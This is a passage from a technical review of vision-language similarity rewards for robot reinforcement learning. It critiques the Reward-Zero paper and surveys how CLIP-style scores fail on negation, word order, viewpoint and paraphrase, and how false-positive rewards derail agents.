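The choice of base reward matters more in this case. If r_base is Φ itself, the robot in the example receives a negative reward at every step, between −0.146 and −0.081. With no other reward per step, it would gain by ending the episode early, even by failing. If r_base is the change in Φ, the rewards for the whole task add up to just 0.065. Zhang and colleagues present both options but don't say which they used in training.

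Whether the robot gains by waiting also depends on the training code. The Reward-Zero experiments use the ManiSkill simulator, and ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.vector.wrappers.gymnasium* ends a training episode at success by default. However, the PPO code for ManiSkill in Tao's (2024) *RL Robotics Speedrun* adds the critic's estimate of future reward whenever an episode stops, even at success. A robot that finishes then gets credit for roughly the reward it could have collected by continuing, which removes much of the advantage of waiting. The Reward-Zero paper does not identify its PPO code.

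### A small benchmark for the potential

Before training any robots, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the potential rises as a task progresses. They took six successful episodes from ManiSkill. Two showed a robot opening a drawer, and the other four showed a four-legged robot walking to a target, an arm pushing a cube to a target, an arm inserting a peg into a hole, and an arm stacking one cube on another. They selected four images from each episode, at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion, which gave 24 images and 18 transitions between consecutive images.

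They defined four measures:

- Forward transition accuracy is the share of the 18 transitions for which the reward is above 0.001.
- Monotonicity is the share of transitions in which the potential strictly increases. The results table instead counts the episodes in which it increases every time.
- Spearman correlation compares the order of the images by completion with their order by potential. The paper defines this measure but gives no results for it.
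- Jump detection checks whether going directly from the first image to the last brings a reward above 0.001.

The study compared the CLIP potential with three ways of prompting the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-3B to write captions. A small MiniLM sentence encoder embedded the captions.

| Method | Forward transitions | Jumps | Fully monotonic episodes | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with first-image penalty | 13/18 | 6/6 | 2/6 | about 5 ms |
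| Captions of scene and progress, goal shown | 12/18 | 5/6 | 2/6 | about 2 s |
| Captions of scene only, goal hidden | 12/18 | 6/6 | 1/6 | about 2 s |
| Captions of completed actions only | 0/18 | 0/6 | 0/6 | about 2 s |

CLIP is clearly faster, but its lead in accuracy over the two better prompts is a single transition. An accuracy of 13 out of 18 (72%) has a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 88%. This interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes the transitions are independent although each episode supplies three. Random guessing would get 13 or more right about one time in 20. The paper notes that the CLIP results are deterministic, but this only means that the same images always get the same scores, and six other episodes could give a different result.

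The first-image penalty also makes parts of the test easier to pass. The first image has a similarity of 1 to itself, so any later image that looks different receives a smaller penalty. If the last image has a similarity of 0.90 to the first, the jump counts as detected unless the similarity to the goal text falls by more than about 0.04. A CLIP potential with an unrelated goal text could therefore pass many of the jump tests.

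Six of the 18 transitions start from the first image and get the same help. CLIP probably got all six right, in which case it got only 7 of the other 12 right. The published comparison doesn't include a version without the penalty or one with the wrong goal text, either of which would have shown how much the language contributes.

The CLIP potential failed to rise on at least one step in four of the six episodes. Zhang and colleagues found that it worked best when the task visibly changes the scene, and they describe it as reliably monotonic for the drawer and the walking robot. But those tasks account for three episodes, and the table lists only two as fully monotonic, so at least one of the three must have had a step on which the potential didn't rise.

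The scores for inserting the peg and stacking the cubes changed less. The peg is about 7 pixels across in the 224 × 224 image that CLIP receives. ViT-B/32 divides this image into 32 × 32 pixel squares, and the peg fits inside one. The researchers suggest trying ViT-B/16, which uses 16 × 16 pixel squares. This might help, but the peg would still fit inside a single square.

The benchmark is also limited because all its images come from successful episodes, shown in order. It tests whether the score rises when the robot makes progress, but not whether it stays low when the robot makes none. The image with the arm in front of the camera, for example, would not appear in it. Zhang and colleagues justify the first-image penalty on the grounds that episodes always progress forward from the initial state. This is true of the recorded successes, but an untrained robot moves back and forth, falls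 over, or pushes the wrong object.

### Goal echo

Goal echo occurs when a caption repeats the goal regardless of what the image shows. Suppose the prompt contains the goal "Open the drawer by pulling the handle" and the image shows a closed drawer. A caption such as "The robot is opening the drawer by pulling the handle" has nearly the same embedding as the goal, so the potential is already high at 0% completion, and the score can rise only a little when the drawer opens.

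Zhang and colleagues observed this with goals phrased as commands, so they used end-state descriptions throughout the benchmark. The captioner still reported progress that had not occurred, in one case describing a peg as "partially inserted" when it was lying on the table. The sentence encoder introduced further errors by giving similar embeddings to captions with different meanings.

Hiding the goal from the captioner rules out goal echo, since there is no goal text to repeat. But the captioner then has no information about which details matter, so it may describe the cabinet and the arm at length and leave out how far the drawer is open. In the benchmark, hiding the goal did not change forward transition accuracy. It gained one jump and lost one fully monotonic episode, which is too little to show that either prompt is better.

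The remaining prompt was meant to keep the captioner from reporting progress that hadn't happened. It asked the captioner to list only actions that had visibly been completed and to write "No actions completed" if it was uncertain. The captioner wrote this phrase for every image, including those of finished tasks. Identical captions have identical embeddings, so the potential never changed, and the method scored zero on every measure. The captioner may have failed partly because a still image shows the state of a scene but not the actions that led to it; an open drawer, for example, could have been open from the start.

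The zero also suggests that the benchmark measures only the change in Φ and leaves out the completion bonus in the full Reward-Zero formula. The full formula adds this bonus even when the potential is constant. At a constant similarity of 0.2, for example, the bonus would be about 0.003 per step, which is above the threshold of 0.001.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B has only about 3 billion parameters. A stronger captioner might avoid some of these errors but would probably be even slower.

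### Training a four-legged robot

Zhang and colleagues then used the CLIP potential in training. Their main experiment is AnymalC-Reach, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to walk to a target. They compared PPO with and without Reward-Zero, keeping the environment and other training settings the same.

Both groups also received ManiSkill's own hand-written reward, so this was not a test of learning from a sparse reward. According to ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.quadruped.quadruped_reach*, the target is 2 to 3 metres ahead of the robot and up to 1 metre to either side. The robot succeeds if it gets within 0.35 metres without falling, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. In its normalized form, the reward at each step is

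r = [1 + 2(1 − tanh d) − penalties] / 3

where d is the distance to the target in metres. The function tanh d is 0 at the target and approaches 1 far away from it. The penalties cover bouncing, tilting, unwanted contacts and joint angles far from a normal standing position. A fall brings a reward of 0 and ends the episode. Without penalties, the robot receives about 0.34 per step at a distance of 2.5 metres and 0.78 at the edge of the target zone.

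Over 2 million training steps, the robot with Reward-Zero had a higher success rate and total reward than the robot without it. The total reward is a fair comparison only if the evaluation leaves out Reward-Zero's extra signal, which does not count toward the success rate. The paper does not specify whether the signal was left out.

The paper plots mean values but doesn't state how many training runs they represent. PPO results can vary considerably with the random seed (the starting point for a run's random numbers), so without the number of runs, a reader can't judge how much of the difference is due to chance. *ManiSkill3* (2024), which describes a newer version of the simulator, averages its PPO curves over five seeds and shows 95% confidence intervals. Tao uses ten seeds.

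Zhang and colleagues also found that training was smoother. The critic's error fluctuated less, the size of policy updates varied less, and the robot's choice of actions became less random sooner. These measurements fit their view that Reward-Zero stabilizes learning, but they could also result from earlier success. A robot that already walks to the target visits a narrower range of states, and their values are easier for the critic to predict. Less random actions also don't show that the policy is good, since a robot can settle on a poor one.

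It is not obvious why Reward-Zero should help here, since the hand-written reward already uses the exact distance to the target, which measures progress better than a comparison of images does. It may help because the hand-written reward is almost flat far from the target. Moving 10 centimetres closer raises that reward by only 0.002 per step at a distance of 2.5 metres, compared with about 0.05 at half a metre. A similarity score could therefore add some guidance at the start of the walk.

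The size of this effect depends on the base reward. If Φ rises evenly by 0.065 over the walk, as in the drawer example, moving 10 centimetres closer raises it by about 0.003. If r_base is Φ itself, the robot receives that increase at every later step, which would more than double the guidance from the hand-written reward at long range. If r_base is the change in Φ, the robot receives the 0.003 only once, and the effect is much smaller.

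The goal text, "The quadruped robot is at the target position", may also have contributed little. It doesn't mention the green sphere that marks the target in the simulator, or any other visible feature of the target. The target also moves to a new place in each episode, while the first-image penalty can reward walking away from the start in any direction. Training with the penalty alone, or with an unrelated sentence, would show how much the goal text contributes.

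The paper's abstract claims more broadly that Reward-Zero outperforms common reward-shaping methods and solves some complex tasks that hand-written rewards could not. But AnymalC-Reach is the only task the paper names in a training comparison, and ManiSkill describes the existing reward for that task as working, apart from an unnatural gait. Testing Reward-Zero's intended use would require turning off the hand-written rewards. Four of the five benchmark tasks are in the small standard set listed in ManiSkill's *Baselines*, and every task in that set comes with a dense reward.

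### Changing the bonus and the scoring interval

Zhang and colleagues also compared values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 for the bonus weight β, and 0.1 gave the best overall results. They call 0.1 their default, although the default in their description of the method is 0.5.

They used two measures of success, both defined on ManiSkill's *Setup* page. "Success once" means that the robot succeeded at some point in the episode, and "success at end" means that it was in a successful state on the final step. Evaluation episodes continue after a success, so a robot that walks straight through the target zone counts only under "success once". With β = 0.1, the robot reached a perfect "success once" score early in training and did well on "success at end", so it was not waiting just outside the target zone, which the completion bonus could in theory encourage.

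The visible effect of β is surprising. If σ stays near 0.0004, raising β from 0.05 to 0.2 changes the reward by less than 0.0001 per step, while the hand-written reward is several thousand times larger. Such a small change should have no systematic effect on learning. The training runs may have used different values of τ or k from those in the paper. Or β may have multiplied the whole Reward-Zero signal and not just the bonus, which would fit the researchers' name for it here, "scale parameter". The differences could also be chance variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues plan to release their code after peer review, which should show the settings they used.

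The other experiment varied how often the program computes the reward. The default interval of 25 led to a slightly higher final reward than an interval of 50. If the interval counts steps, the program computes the reward at most eight times in a 200-step episode. The paper does not explain what the robot receives on the other steps.

This default weakens one of the arguments for CLIP. Zhang and colleagues say CLIP is fast enough to compute a reward at every step, whereas captions would be practical only every 25 to 50 steps. But they computed the CLIP reward at an interval within that same range.

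Even captioning only every 25th step of a 2-million-step run would take about 44 hours. Scoring every step with CLIP would take about 2.8 hours, which is still long for a fast simulator. In *ManiSkill3*, PPO learned to pick up a cube in about a minute when given the exact object positions. Processing images in batches, as in VLM-RM, could make a reward at every step practical.

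## What must hold for similarity to track progress

Even in successful episodes, Reward-Zero's CLIP potential did not always rise as the robot advanced. For similarity to track progress, seven things have to hold:

1. The text covers everything that matters.
2. The image or caption shows the decisive fact.
3. The encoder represents that fact, including word order, positions, negation and small objects.
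4. Similarity rises along good routes to the goal, even those that first lead away from it.
5. Irrelevant changes, such as lighting, move the score less than relevant ones.
6. Rewording the instruction leaves the score much the same.
7. All this still holds in the unusual states that a learning agent reaches.

### What the text leaves out

The description "The cabinet drawer is fully open" omits other things the cabinet's owner would want, such as the cabinet staying upright and the vase on top not falling. An image of an open drawer next to a broken vase still fits the description. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that language can leave out physical details of progress, especially in longer tasks with more interaction. A goal image or a demonstration supplies many of these details, but someone has to produce it, and the score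 becomes sensitive to viewpoint and scene layout.

Adding detail to the text can make the reward worse. Encoders handle "not" badly, so adding "and the vase has not fallen" can raise the similarity score of states where the vase has fallen. Similarity is safer as a potential-based shaping reward than as the whole objective, because the task's own reward can then cover what the text omits. If that reward covers the vase, the shaping cannot make breaking it the best policy, and leaving the vase out of the text only makes the shaping less helpful.

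### What the camera does not show

Suppose the goal is "The battery is inside the remote control". Once the cover is closed, the camera image looks the same with or without a battery, so no encoder can distinguish the two cases. A doorbell looks the same before and after someone presses it, so the image can't show whether someone pressed it earlier.

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, labelled 1,117 videos of real robots by whether each camera view shows enough to judge the task, and over a third of the single views did not. They then gave progress-judging models the same stretches of the same episodes from a good and a poor view. Nearly every model was worse at telling advances from setbacks with the poor view, and none had a way to report that the evidence was insufficient. These models were trained or prompted, unlike a plain cosine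 similarity, but cosine similarity can't report insufficient evidence either, because it gives a number whatever the image shows.

More cameras help. The five models that accept several views separately all did better with a poor main view plus two other cameras than with a good main view alone.

### Word order and position

*Winoground* (2022) was an early test of whether encoders represent how words combine. *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models* (2023) describes it as 400 sets of two images and two captions, where the captions in each set use the same words in a different order. The text score is the share of sets in which a model picks the right caption for both images, and the image score is the share in which it picks the right image for both captions. The group score is the share in which it does both. A model that scored image-caption pairs at random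 would get 25% on text, 25% on image and about 17% on group.

The image score is the relevant one because a reward compares different images with one fixed text. On three small subsets, CLIP's image scores were 0%, 4% and 6%, while people scored 91%, 93% and 41%. The 0% was for images from the same photo series, which are the most like successive frames from a robot's camera. Some items are difficult for reasons other than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) reports that later work found that 19.5% of the items require complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text.

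Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave the problem its usual name in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022). A bag of words records which words occur but not how they fit together. In their test, summarized in *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026), a model must choose between a caption such as "a crouching cat and an open door" and one with the two adjectives swapped, or find the right caption among scrambled versions. Lubana, Brehmer and colleagues point out in *FoMo rewards* (2023) that "Do A then B" and "Do B then A" have nearly the same embedding, so a robot's reward for a two-part task hardly depends on the order of the parts.

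Newer encoders still have the problem. In *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026) rendered pairs of simple scenes that differ by one swap, such as two objects trading colours. CLIP's group score was 1.4%. Two versions each of the newer SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder scored between 3.8% and 8.5%. Scores below 17% are possible because an encoder that prefers the same caption for both images fails the whole set.

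Miranda and colleagues attribute the problem more to the comparison than to the encoders, since a single cosine between two whole-input vectors can fail to reflect which colour belongs to which shape. They cut each image into crops and each caption into phrases such as "red sphere", matched each phrase to its best crop, and averaged the cosines. Group scores rose to between 25% and 56% without any retraining. Scores on colour swaps improved most, to 76% or more. Scores on size swaps stayed between 5% and 18%, so this method would be of little use for rewarding a robot that should pick up the larger of two cubes.

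Left and right are especially difficult to distinguish by caption similarity. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, gave ten encoders a caption and two photographs of the same pair of objects, with their left-right order reversed between the photographs. The encoders chose the correct photograph 50.2% of the time on average, no better than guessing. Yet a simple classifier could recover the answer from the image embeddings with 77–99% accuracy, after subtracting the embedding of each photograph's mirror image. The image embeddings therefore contained the left-right information, but the caption embeddings did not align with the direction that encoded it. A search through a million captions found a wording that worked for only one of the ten encoders, so rewriting the goal text is unlikely to help.

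In a second test, with objects pasted onto a plain background, the final embedding itself had lost the information in nine of the ten encoders. It showed whether the objects were side by side or one above the other, but not which was where. The encoders' earlier output, with one vector per patch of the image, still contained the answer. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou therefore compute positions from the patches. For "A left of B", they add a score proportional to

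Σⱼ xⱼ pⱼ · (t(B) − t(A))

where pⱼ is the vector of patch j, xⱼ is its horizontal position from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and t(A) and t(B) are the text embeddings of the two object names. The sum is high when the patches that match B are on the right and those that match A are on the left.

On 118,287 photographs, this raised the accuracy of left–right comparisons from about 52% to between 81% and 96%, depending on the encoder. It requires the two objects and the relation as separate inputs, and it does not cover "in front of" or "behind". An object detector that compared the two objects' positions was about as accurate and may be the simpler choice for a robot. More training captions about positions did not fix the plain cosine, which averaged 50.0% accuracy across 24 CLIP models trained from scratch, some with a spatial relation in every caption.

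A high benchmark score is a poor guide to choosing an encoder. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) found that no tested model kept more information about spatial relations than a bag of words, and that the model with the best score on one relation benchmark kept the least. For small objects such as Reward-Zero's peg, cropping helps if the program crops the original camera image before shrinking it to the encoder's input size, because shrinking discards detail that later cropping can't recover.

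### Negation

If a robot's goal is "There is no cup on the table", a reward based on CLIP would probably fall when the robot removes the cup. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ranked photographs by their match with "a X" and with "no X" for many objects X. The two rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.94. For "no X", a photograph without the object outscored one with it 11.2% of the time, whereas guessing would give 50%. Five CLIP variants trained further on negation or word order scored between 9.3% and 19.0%.

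CLIP's training data explains much of this. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) note in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* that people rarely caption a picture with what is absent from it, and that a training batch rarely contains both a caption and its negation. An encoder can therefore match most pairs by their content words alone. The text encoder does represent negation internally, and a simple classifier using these internal representations separated captions from their negated versions with at least 99% accuracy. Sammani and colleagues strengthened this signal, which raised the share of correct top search results from 45% to 54% on short negated queries.

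When the goal is for an object to be absent, it is easier to score the object's presence and reverse the result. Alshehri and colleagues' version of this was right 88.7% of the time. The robot clearing the table could use the negative of the similarity to "a cup on the table" as its potential. But Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026) point out in *Negation Through Affirmation* that this works only when the object's presence alone determines whether the goal is met. For "a fruit not in a bowl", both the fruit and the bowl can be visible whether or not the goal is met. Where possible, a positive description such as "The drawer is closed" avoids the problem.

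Text embeddings can also miss negation, so converting the image to a caption does not avoid the problem. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), negating a long sentence left the cosine between the two versions at 0.98, while adding two harmless words lowered it to 0.96. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains that text encoders learn meaning from context, and a sentence and its negation tend to appear in similar contexts. The caption "the drawer is not open" could therefore earn nearly the full reward for opening the drawer.

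### The gap between image and text embeddings

CLIP's image embeddings lie in one part of the shared space and its text embeddings in another, which complicates the choice of a threshold. Let μ be the average image embedding and ν the average text embedding. A particular image is then μ + a and a particular goal text is ν + b, and with all embeddings scaled to length 1, their cosine is

(μ + a) · (ν + b) = μ·ν + a·ν + μ·b + a·b

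The first term is the same for every image and text, the second depends only on the image, and the third depends only on the text. Only a·b depends on how well the image fits the text. The training loss does little to close the gap because it compares cosines with one another, so adding the same constant to all of them leaves the loss unchanged.

A threshold has to allow for all four terms. Suppose μ·b is 0.02 for one goal text and −0.02 for another. If both use a threshold of 0.28, the second goal needs a match 0.04 better to reach it. That difference corresponds to more than a third of the drawer's travel in the earlier example, where the score rose from 0.20 to 0.29. Pokhrel and colleagues fitted a separate reference level for each encoder, using images labelled by an object detector. They also needed different levels for whole images and for crops.

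Rewarding changes in the score reduces this problem because the first and third terms cancel, apart from the small effect of γ. The image term can still change during an episode, for example when the view becomes cluttered. Subtracting the similarity to a baseline text, which is in effect what Rocamonde and colleagues' full correction does, also removes the image term.

### Resemblance and remaining distance

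Similarity measures how much a state resembles the goal, but a learning agent needs a measure of how many steps away the goal is. The two often agree, but not always. For example, if the goal is "The lid is on the jar" and the lid has to be screwed on, a state where the lid rests loosely on the jar closely resembles the goal, even though the agent still has to screw the lid on.

| State | Similarity (invented) | Steps left | Value at γ = 0.99 |
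|---|---|---|---|
| Lid resting crookedly on the jar, threads jammed | 0.29 | 40 | 0.68 |
| Gripper holding the lid straight above the jar | 0.26 | 15 | 0.87 |
| Lid screwed on | 0.30 | 0 | – |

A state's value is the return from a single reward of 1 on completion. The state with the lid on crooked looks almost finished, but the robot has to lift the lid off and start again. Similarity ranks this state above the one with the lid in the gripper, even though the state with the lid in the gripper is much closer to completion.

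If the robot's only reward is the score at each step, it earns more by leaving the lid crooked. Leaving it crooked forever yields a discounted return of 0.29/0.01 = 29, while fixing it yields about 28.7 if the score averages 0.26 over the 40 steps and stays at 0.30 afterwards. With potential-based shaping, fixing the lid remains the best policy, but the robot receives a shaping reward of about −0.03 for lifting the lid off, which discourages that correct move early in training.

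When a real robot backs away to improve its grip, a score based on distance to the goal in embedding space can treat the retreat as a setback, as Liang and colleagues note. A score learned from elapsed time can reward the retreat whether or not it helps.

An agent can still learn if similarity dips on the way to the goal. Rocamonde and colleagues' agents learned Mountain Car from CLIP scores, even though the car first has to back away from the goal. For longer detours, the designer can give each stage its own goal text, starting with "The gripper is holding the lid above the jar". This requires a reliable way to detect which stage the robot has reached. The designer can also train the embedding so that distance reflects how easily the robot can reach the goal. Even then, the number of remaining steps depends on the robot as well as the scene, since a slow robot needs more steps from the same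 state.

### Causes and coincidences

A progress score should respond more to the drawer's position than to the lighting. Plain similarity does not guarantee this. In Rocamonde and colleagues' work with a kneeling robot, colours and the camera affected the results. *GridWM-Judge* reports that models that write text can also change their verdicts on whether an agent succeeded because of harmless differences in rendering.

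Training a reward on the robot's own data can add a further problem, because the data may contain coincidences. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, demonstrated this with pairs of simulated episodes. In the preferred episode of each pair, the robot handles the larger of two cubes. Within each training task, the larger cube always has the same colour. The reward for an episode is an inner product,

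r = φ · θ

where θ is the embedding of the task description from a frozen language model, and φ is the embedding of the episode from a network that the researchers train. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the observed preference:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

In the version with camera images, a reward trained only on picking up the larger cube, which was always red, chose the right episode 83% of the time. When the researchers swapped the colours, its accuracy fell to 17%. The reward depended on colour, even though the task description mentioned "the larger cube".

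Their method, ReCouPLe, adds a reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger". With ψ as the embedding of the reason, it splits the episode's embedding into a part along ψ and a remainder:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ  and  φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The reward splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥·θ and r⊥ = φ⊥·θ. Training then has three aims:

1. The reason part r∥ should predict the preference on its own.
2. The remainder r⊥ should be the same for both episodes. A looser variant only requires it to differ less than r∥ does.
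3. The reason part should not exceed a set share of the total, so that the remainder can still carry other information about the task.

For example, let ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.8, 0.6). Suppose the network has learned only colour, so an episode with the large red cube has the embedding (0, 1) and one with the small blue cube has (0, 0). The rewards are 0.6 and 0, which is the right order. But r∥ is 0 for both, so the reason explains none of the difference. The difference is entirely in r⊥, where training penalizes it. If the network instead represents size in the first entry, the embeddings become (1, 0) and (0, 0). The rewards are then 0.8 and 0, the difference is entirely in r∥, and swapping the colours doesn't change the rewards.

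The table shows how often the reward identified the right episode in tests with camera images after the researchers swapped the colours. They trained all these rewards on several tasks at once.

| Test | Preferences only | With reasons, better variant |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the larger cube, two training tasks | 17% | 71% |
| Picking up the larger cube, four training tasks | 53% | 96% |
| Pushing an object, background colour swapped | 37% | 79% |
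| Pushing past a wall, background colour swapped | 23% | 90% |

These gains are large, but the conditions were favourable. A program supplied the reasons using its knowledge of the true reward, whereas a person's reasons may be vague or wrong. The larger cube was also red in some tasks and blue in others, so the training data as a whole contained evidence against relying on colour. The method does not need a reason for every pair, since in a test without camera images, accuracy fell only from 82% to 78% when three quarters of the pairs had no reason. But it needs many comparisons (1,000 per task in the main cube experiment), so it is less convenient than starting from a goal text alone.

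### Paraphrases

"Open the drawer" and "Pull the drawer open" describe the same task, so an episode should earn the same reward under either instruction. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* on 2,390 real robot episodes with 21,673 paraphrases. The paraphrases changed single words, changed the sentence structure, or switched between describing the action and describing the goal.

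Rewording alone could substantially change a VLM's progress score for the same episode, and even change its judgment from failure to success. Scores varied more when the wording differed more. Larger models and explicit reasoning did not reliably help, but models trained specifically as reward models on robot episodes were considerably more stable.

With cosine similarity, a paraphrase can shift all images' scores by about the same amount, through the text-only term in the formula above. This may push scores across a threshold but hardly affects a reward based on changes in the score. A paraphrase can also change how the images rank, which affects every use of the score. In Alshehri and colleagues' photograph rankings, trivial rewording changed the order only slightly, with a correlation of 0.95 between the rankings before and after. But replacing "and" with "or", which changes the meaning,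 also left a correlation of about 0.94. Stability under rewording is therefore a good sign only if the score does change when the meaning changes. Those photographs also showed very different scenes, whereas successive frames from one robot camera differ much less, so a small change in their scores could reorder them more easily.

Using several phrasings should reduce dependence on any one of them. When Hwang and colleagues replaced their single reason with 16 paraphrases during training, including "cube is bigger" and "smaller cube is not picked", accuracy on picking up the larger cube after the colour swap rose from 82% to 87%.

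### States that only a learner finds

An encoder can pass all these tests on recorded episodes and still mislead an agent, because the agent seeks out the states with the highest scores. Suppose many states are equally far from the goal, and their similarity scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. The largest upward error will typically be about 0.025 among 100 test images and about 0.049 among a million states visited during training. In the drawer example, opening the drawer by a third raised the score by 0.03, so errors would raise the scores of some of the million states by more than that. Real errors are neither independent nor normal, and similar states often share them, which makes them easier for an agent to find again.

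Ordinary recordings contain few of the cases that matter most, so Liang and colleagues had to search specifically for episodes in which a robot wiped without removing the stain, put an object in the wrong place, or achieved something and then lost it. In a study they cite, optimizing a policy against a fixed learned reward could increase both successes and wrong-object failures.

Training on failures is one way to prepare a reward for such states. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained a reward model on one million episodes from 21 kinds of robot, including failed attempts. New policies can still expose new errors in the reward, so the model may need further training on the episodes they produce. The accuracy needed also depends on how the score is used. A score used to pick the best of ten recorded episodes only has to rank the right one first, but in reinforcement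 learning an error in any state the agent can reach may affect what it learns.

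## What false positive rewards do to learning

A false positive can reinforce the wrong behaviour by rewarding a failure, while a false negative weakens the learning signal by giving too little reward to behaviour that fulfils the instruction. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of both from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a vision-language model that graded robot videos out of 5. The model gave a 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where the toy belonged, and a 2 to a robot that had pulled a drawer open as instructed.

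In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues argue that false positives do more damage than false negatives, and that cosine similarity is especially prone to false positives.

### How similarity rewards the wrong behaviour

"Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" differ by one word, so their embeddings can be close even though the two actions lead to very different states. Huang and colleagues call this state entanglement. They also describe composition insensitivity, which affects instructions with several parts. An agent told to "pick up a tool, then fix a machine" may earn a high reward for picking up the tool, or for doing the parts in the wrong order. In each case the agent has to go back and correct its work, so it is further from the goal than its reward indicates.

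To test for these problems, the researchers took matching pairs of episodes and instructions and changed one side of each pair so that the two no longer matched. They played the episode backwards or added "do not" to the instruction. They also joined two episodes and their two instructions, then swapped the order on one side or cut off half of it. The mismatched pairs still received high similarity scores.

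The reward models in these tests were a version of PixL2R, which compares the latest frame with the instruction, and a variant of ELLM, which compares a series of recent frames with preset instructions. Both used CLIP, which the researchers fine-tuned on recordings from each environment. That training included similar spoiled pairs as negative examples, so the models were partly prepared for the tests. Some failures were still unavoidable, because a model that receives only the latest frame cannot detect the order of earlier events.

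### Training in three environments

Huang and colleagues then trained PPO agents in Montezuma's Revenge, Crafter and a Minigrid task in which the agent crosses a grid of nine rooms and touches at least three objects in a set order. Each task had a walkthrough that split it into instructions. For comparison, they trained agents with DEIR, which gives a bonus for novel observations and uses no language. The score in the table combines an agent's success rates on each instruction.

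| Reward added to the task's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| PixL2R version | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM variant | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| PixL2R version and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM variant and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

Averaged over the three environments, the PixL2R version scored 49% below DEIR and the ELLM variant 41% below. PixL2R's gap ranged from 18% in Montezuma to 78% in Minigrid. Neither language reward beat plain PPO in any of them. In Minigrid and Crafter, adding a language reward to DEIR made it much worse.

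Maps of where the Montezuma agents collected reward cover large parts of the rooms, including places where the agent was falling off a cliff. The program moved to the next instruction in the walkthrough once the agent had collected a total reward of 2 for the current one. This probably made the problem worse, because enough false positives could move the program past an instruction the agent had never carried out.

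Good results on recorded data did not prevent these problems. On held-out Crafter recordings, about 98% of the PixL2R version's positive judgments were correct, but an agent in training visits states that the recordings don't contain.

False positives don't explain every result in the table. In Minigrid, the agents often reached a goal without receiving the reward, which the researchers attribute to the game's abstract shapes. In Crafter, the walkthrough led step by step to a diamond and had no instruction for a zombie attack. The researchers acknowledge that following it held the agents back, so even with a perfect reward for following it, the agents might have scored below DEIR.

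### Errors added on purpose

Huang and colleagues tested the two kinds of error separately by replacing the learned reward with a program that read the agent's position from the game. One version removed the reward from some percentage of the subgoals. Another kept all the correct rewards and added one-off rewards of 0.1 at places covering the same percentage of the map. The false rewards lowered the final score more than the missing ones did. The percentages are not quite comparable, though, because 10% of the map contains far more places than 10% of the subgoals.

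Another experiment used three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, with a door as the goal. Its novelty bonus was random network distillation (RND), an alternative to DEIR. The last column shows the area under the total reward curve during training, so a higher number means faster learning.

| Reward added to PPO | Reached the door | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – |
| Correct instruction rewards | 100% | 0.287 |
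| Novelty | 100% | 0.550 |
| Novelty and correct instruction rewards | 100% | 0.608 |
| Novelty, with small extra rewards near each subgoal | 73% | 0.183 |
| Novelty, with instruction rewards in any order | 17% | 0.051 |

The extra rewards near subgoals also went to agents that were falling off a nearby cliff. When instructions could be rewarded in any order, agents kept pursuing the reward for the last one, "walk left to the door", without first getting the key that opens it. Completing every instruction would still have earned them the most reward, but they got stuck before they learned to do so.

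Huang and colleagues treat the agent with only the novelty bonus as an extreme case of false negatives, because it receives no instruction rewards. By that measure, missing every instruction reward does little harm (0.550 against 0.608), while false rewards do severe harm. But this comparison depends on the novelty bonus, which keeps the agent exploring when instruction rewards are missing. Without the bonus, removing the instruction rewards reduced success from 100% to 0%.

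### Heuristic-guided reinforcement learning

The theoretical part of the argument builds on Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. A heuristic h(s) is a guess at the best expected return from state s. The agent learns from an altered reward and a smaller discount:

r̃ = r + (1 − λ)γh(s')  and  γ̃ = λγ

The number λ ranges from 0, where the agent looks only one step ahead and relies on the heuristic h for everything later, to 1, which gives the original task. Potential-based shaping can use the same h, but it keeps the full discount, so the agent still has to learn the long-term consequences of its actions. Shortening the horizon makes learning easier but introduces bias, since a bad heuristic can now change which policy is best. Cheng and colleagues therefore raise λ during training, which gradually restores the original task.

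A useful heuristic mainly has to rank states correctly. Cheng and colleagues tested a chain of ten states where the best policy always moves right. When they used the values of a random policy as the heuristic h, the agent found the best policy at λ = 0.5. The values of a short-sighted policy did not lead to the best policy at that setting, although that policy performed better than the random one from the starting state.

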